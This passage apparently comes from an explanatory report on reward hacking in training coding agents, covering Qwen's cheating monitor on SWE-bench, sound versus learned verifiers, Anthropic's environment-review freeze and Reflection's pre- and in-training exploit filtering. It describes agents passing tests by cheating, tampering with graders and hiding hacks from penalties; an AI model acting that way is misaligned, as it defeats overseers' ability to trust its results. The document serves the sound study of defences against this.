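In the experiments, the Qwen team filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests and added a monitor to detect cheating in the agent's actions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This is strong evidence that the combined system's improved checks help, but it doesn't prove that every fixed grader must eventually fail.

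Some tasks can be specified completely. For example, an exact arithmetic checker accepts only the right sum, however capable the model is. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares a verifier that runs programs with a learned one that predicts their quality. For each verifier, the experiment generated up to 2,048 programs and kept the one with the highest score. With a single program, the average true score was 0.079 for both. With 2,048, it reached 0.831 for the verifier that runs programs. For the learned verifier, it peaked at about 512 programs and then fell to 0.104, because the programs it scored highest were increasingly ones it had overrated.

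This shows that stronger selection makes an unsound verifier less reliable but not a sound one. But training a policy differs from choosing among samples, and a more capable policy might write exploits that none of the 2,048 programs contained. Running a program is also a sound check only if the tests cover what matters.

A second experiment in the paper supports the Qwen team's view for learned verifiers. Over ten rounds of selection, the true score fell from 0.154 to 0.125 with an unchanging verifier, but rose to 0.306 with one anchored to real outcomes.

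The claim that no fixed reward stays safe therefore seems too broad, but it is a reasonable warning for most coding tasks, which have no complete specification. Even an exact scoring rule runs on a computer that a capable policy may tamper with. For this reason, Zarov and colleagues kept the reference answers and the final integrity checks outside the sandbox.

An audit before training also has to account for how capable the policy will be by the end of the run. How many exploits the audit finds depends on the attacker's strength, and a lab training its best model may not have a stronger model to use as the attacker.

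### When repairs fall behind

New loopholes can also accumulate when a company adds environments faster than it can check them. Anthropic reports in its statement of 31 August 2026 that this had happened by the spring, when reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. An automated system already reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged.

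In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use. That figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors, so it doesn't measure how many were hackable. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers wrongly dismissed automated warnings. A better reading of the reward code would not have helped in those cases, since the automated checks had already found the problem.

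Anthropic attributed the backlog mainly to the volume of new environments, which differs from the Qwen team's argument about capability. But in a later account of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a way to combine checks before and during training. Reflection collected several million tasks and kept nearly one million. For software tasks, language models first read the instructions, tests and reference solution. Other models then explored the project and tried to write incomplete solutions that would still pass the tests.

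For tasks in a computer terminal, the reference solution had to earn full reward five times out of five, and a script that did nothing had to earn no reward. Another agent received a list of known reward hacks and tried to cheat, and Reflection removed every task where it succeeded.

During training, the grader tested software patches on a separate machine, so changes to the agent's machine couldn't affect the result. A language model then examined every passing patch and gave no reward to those it judged to be hacks. But penalising detected hacks can teach a model to hide them. Reflection also searched groups of rollouts for suspicious passes and inconsistent grades. New hacks still appeared during training despite the earlier filtering, and Reflection removed the tasks that had allowed them.
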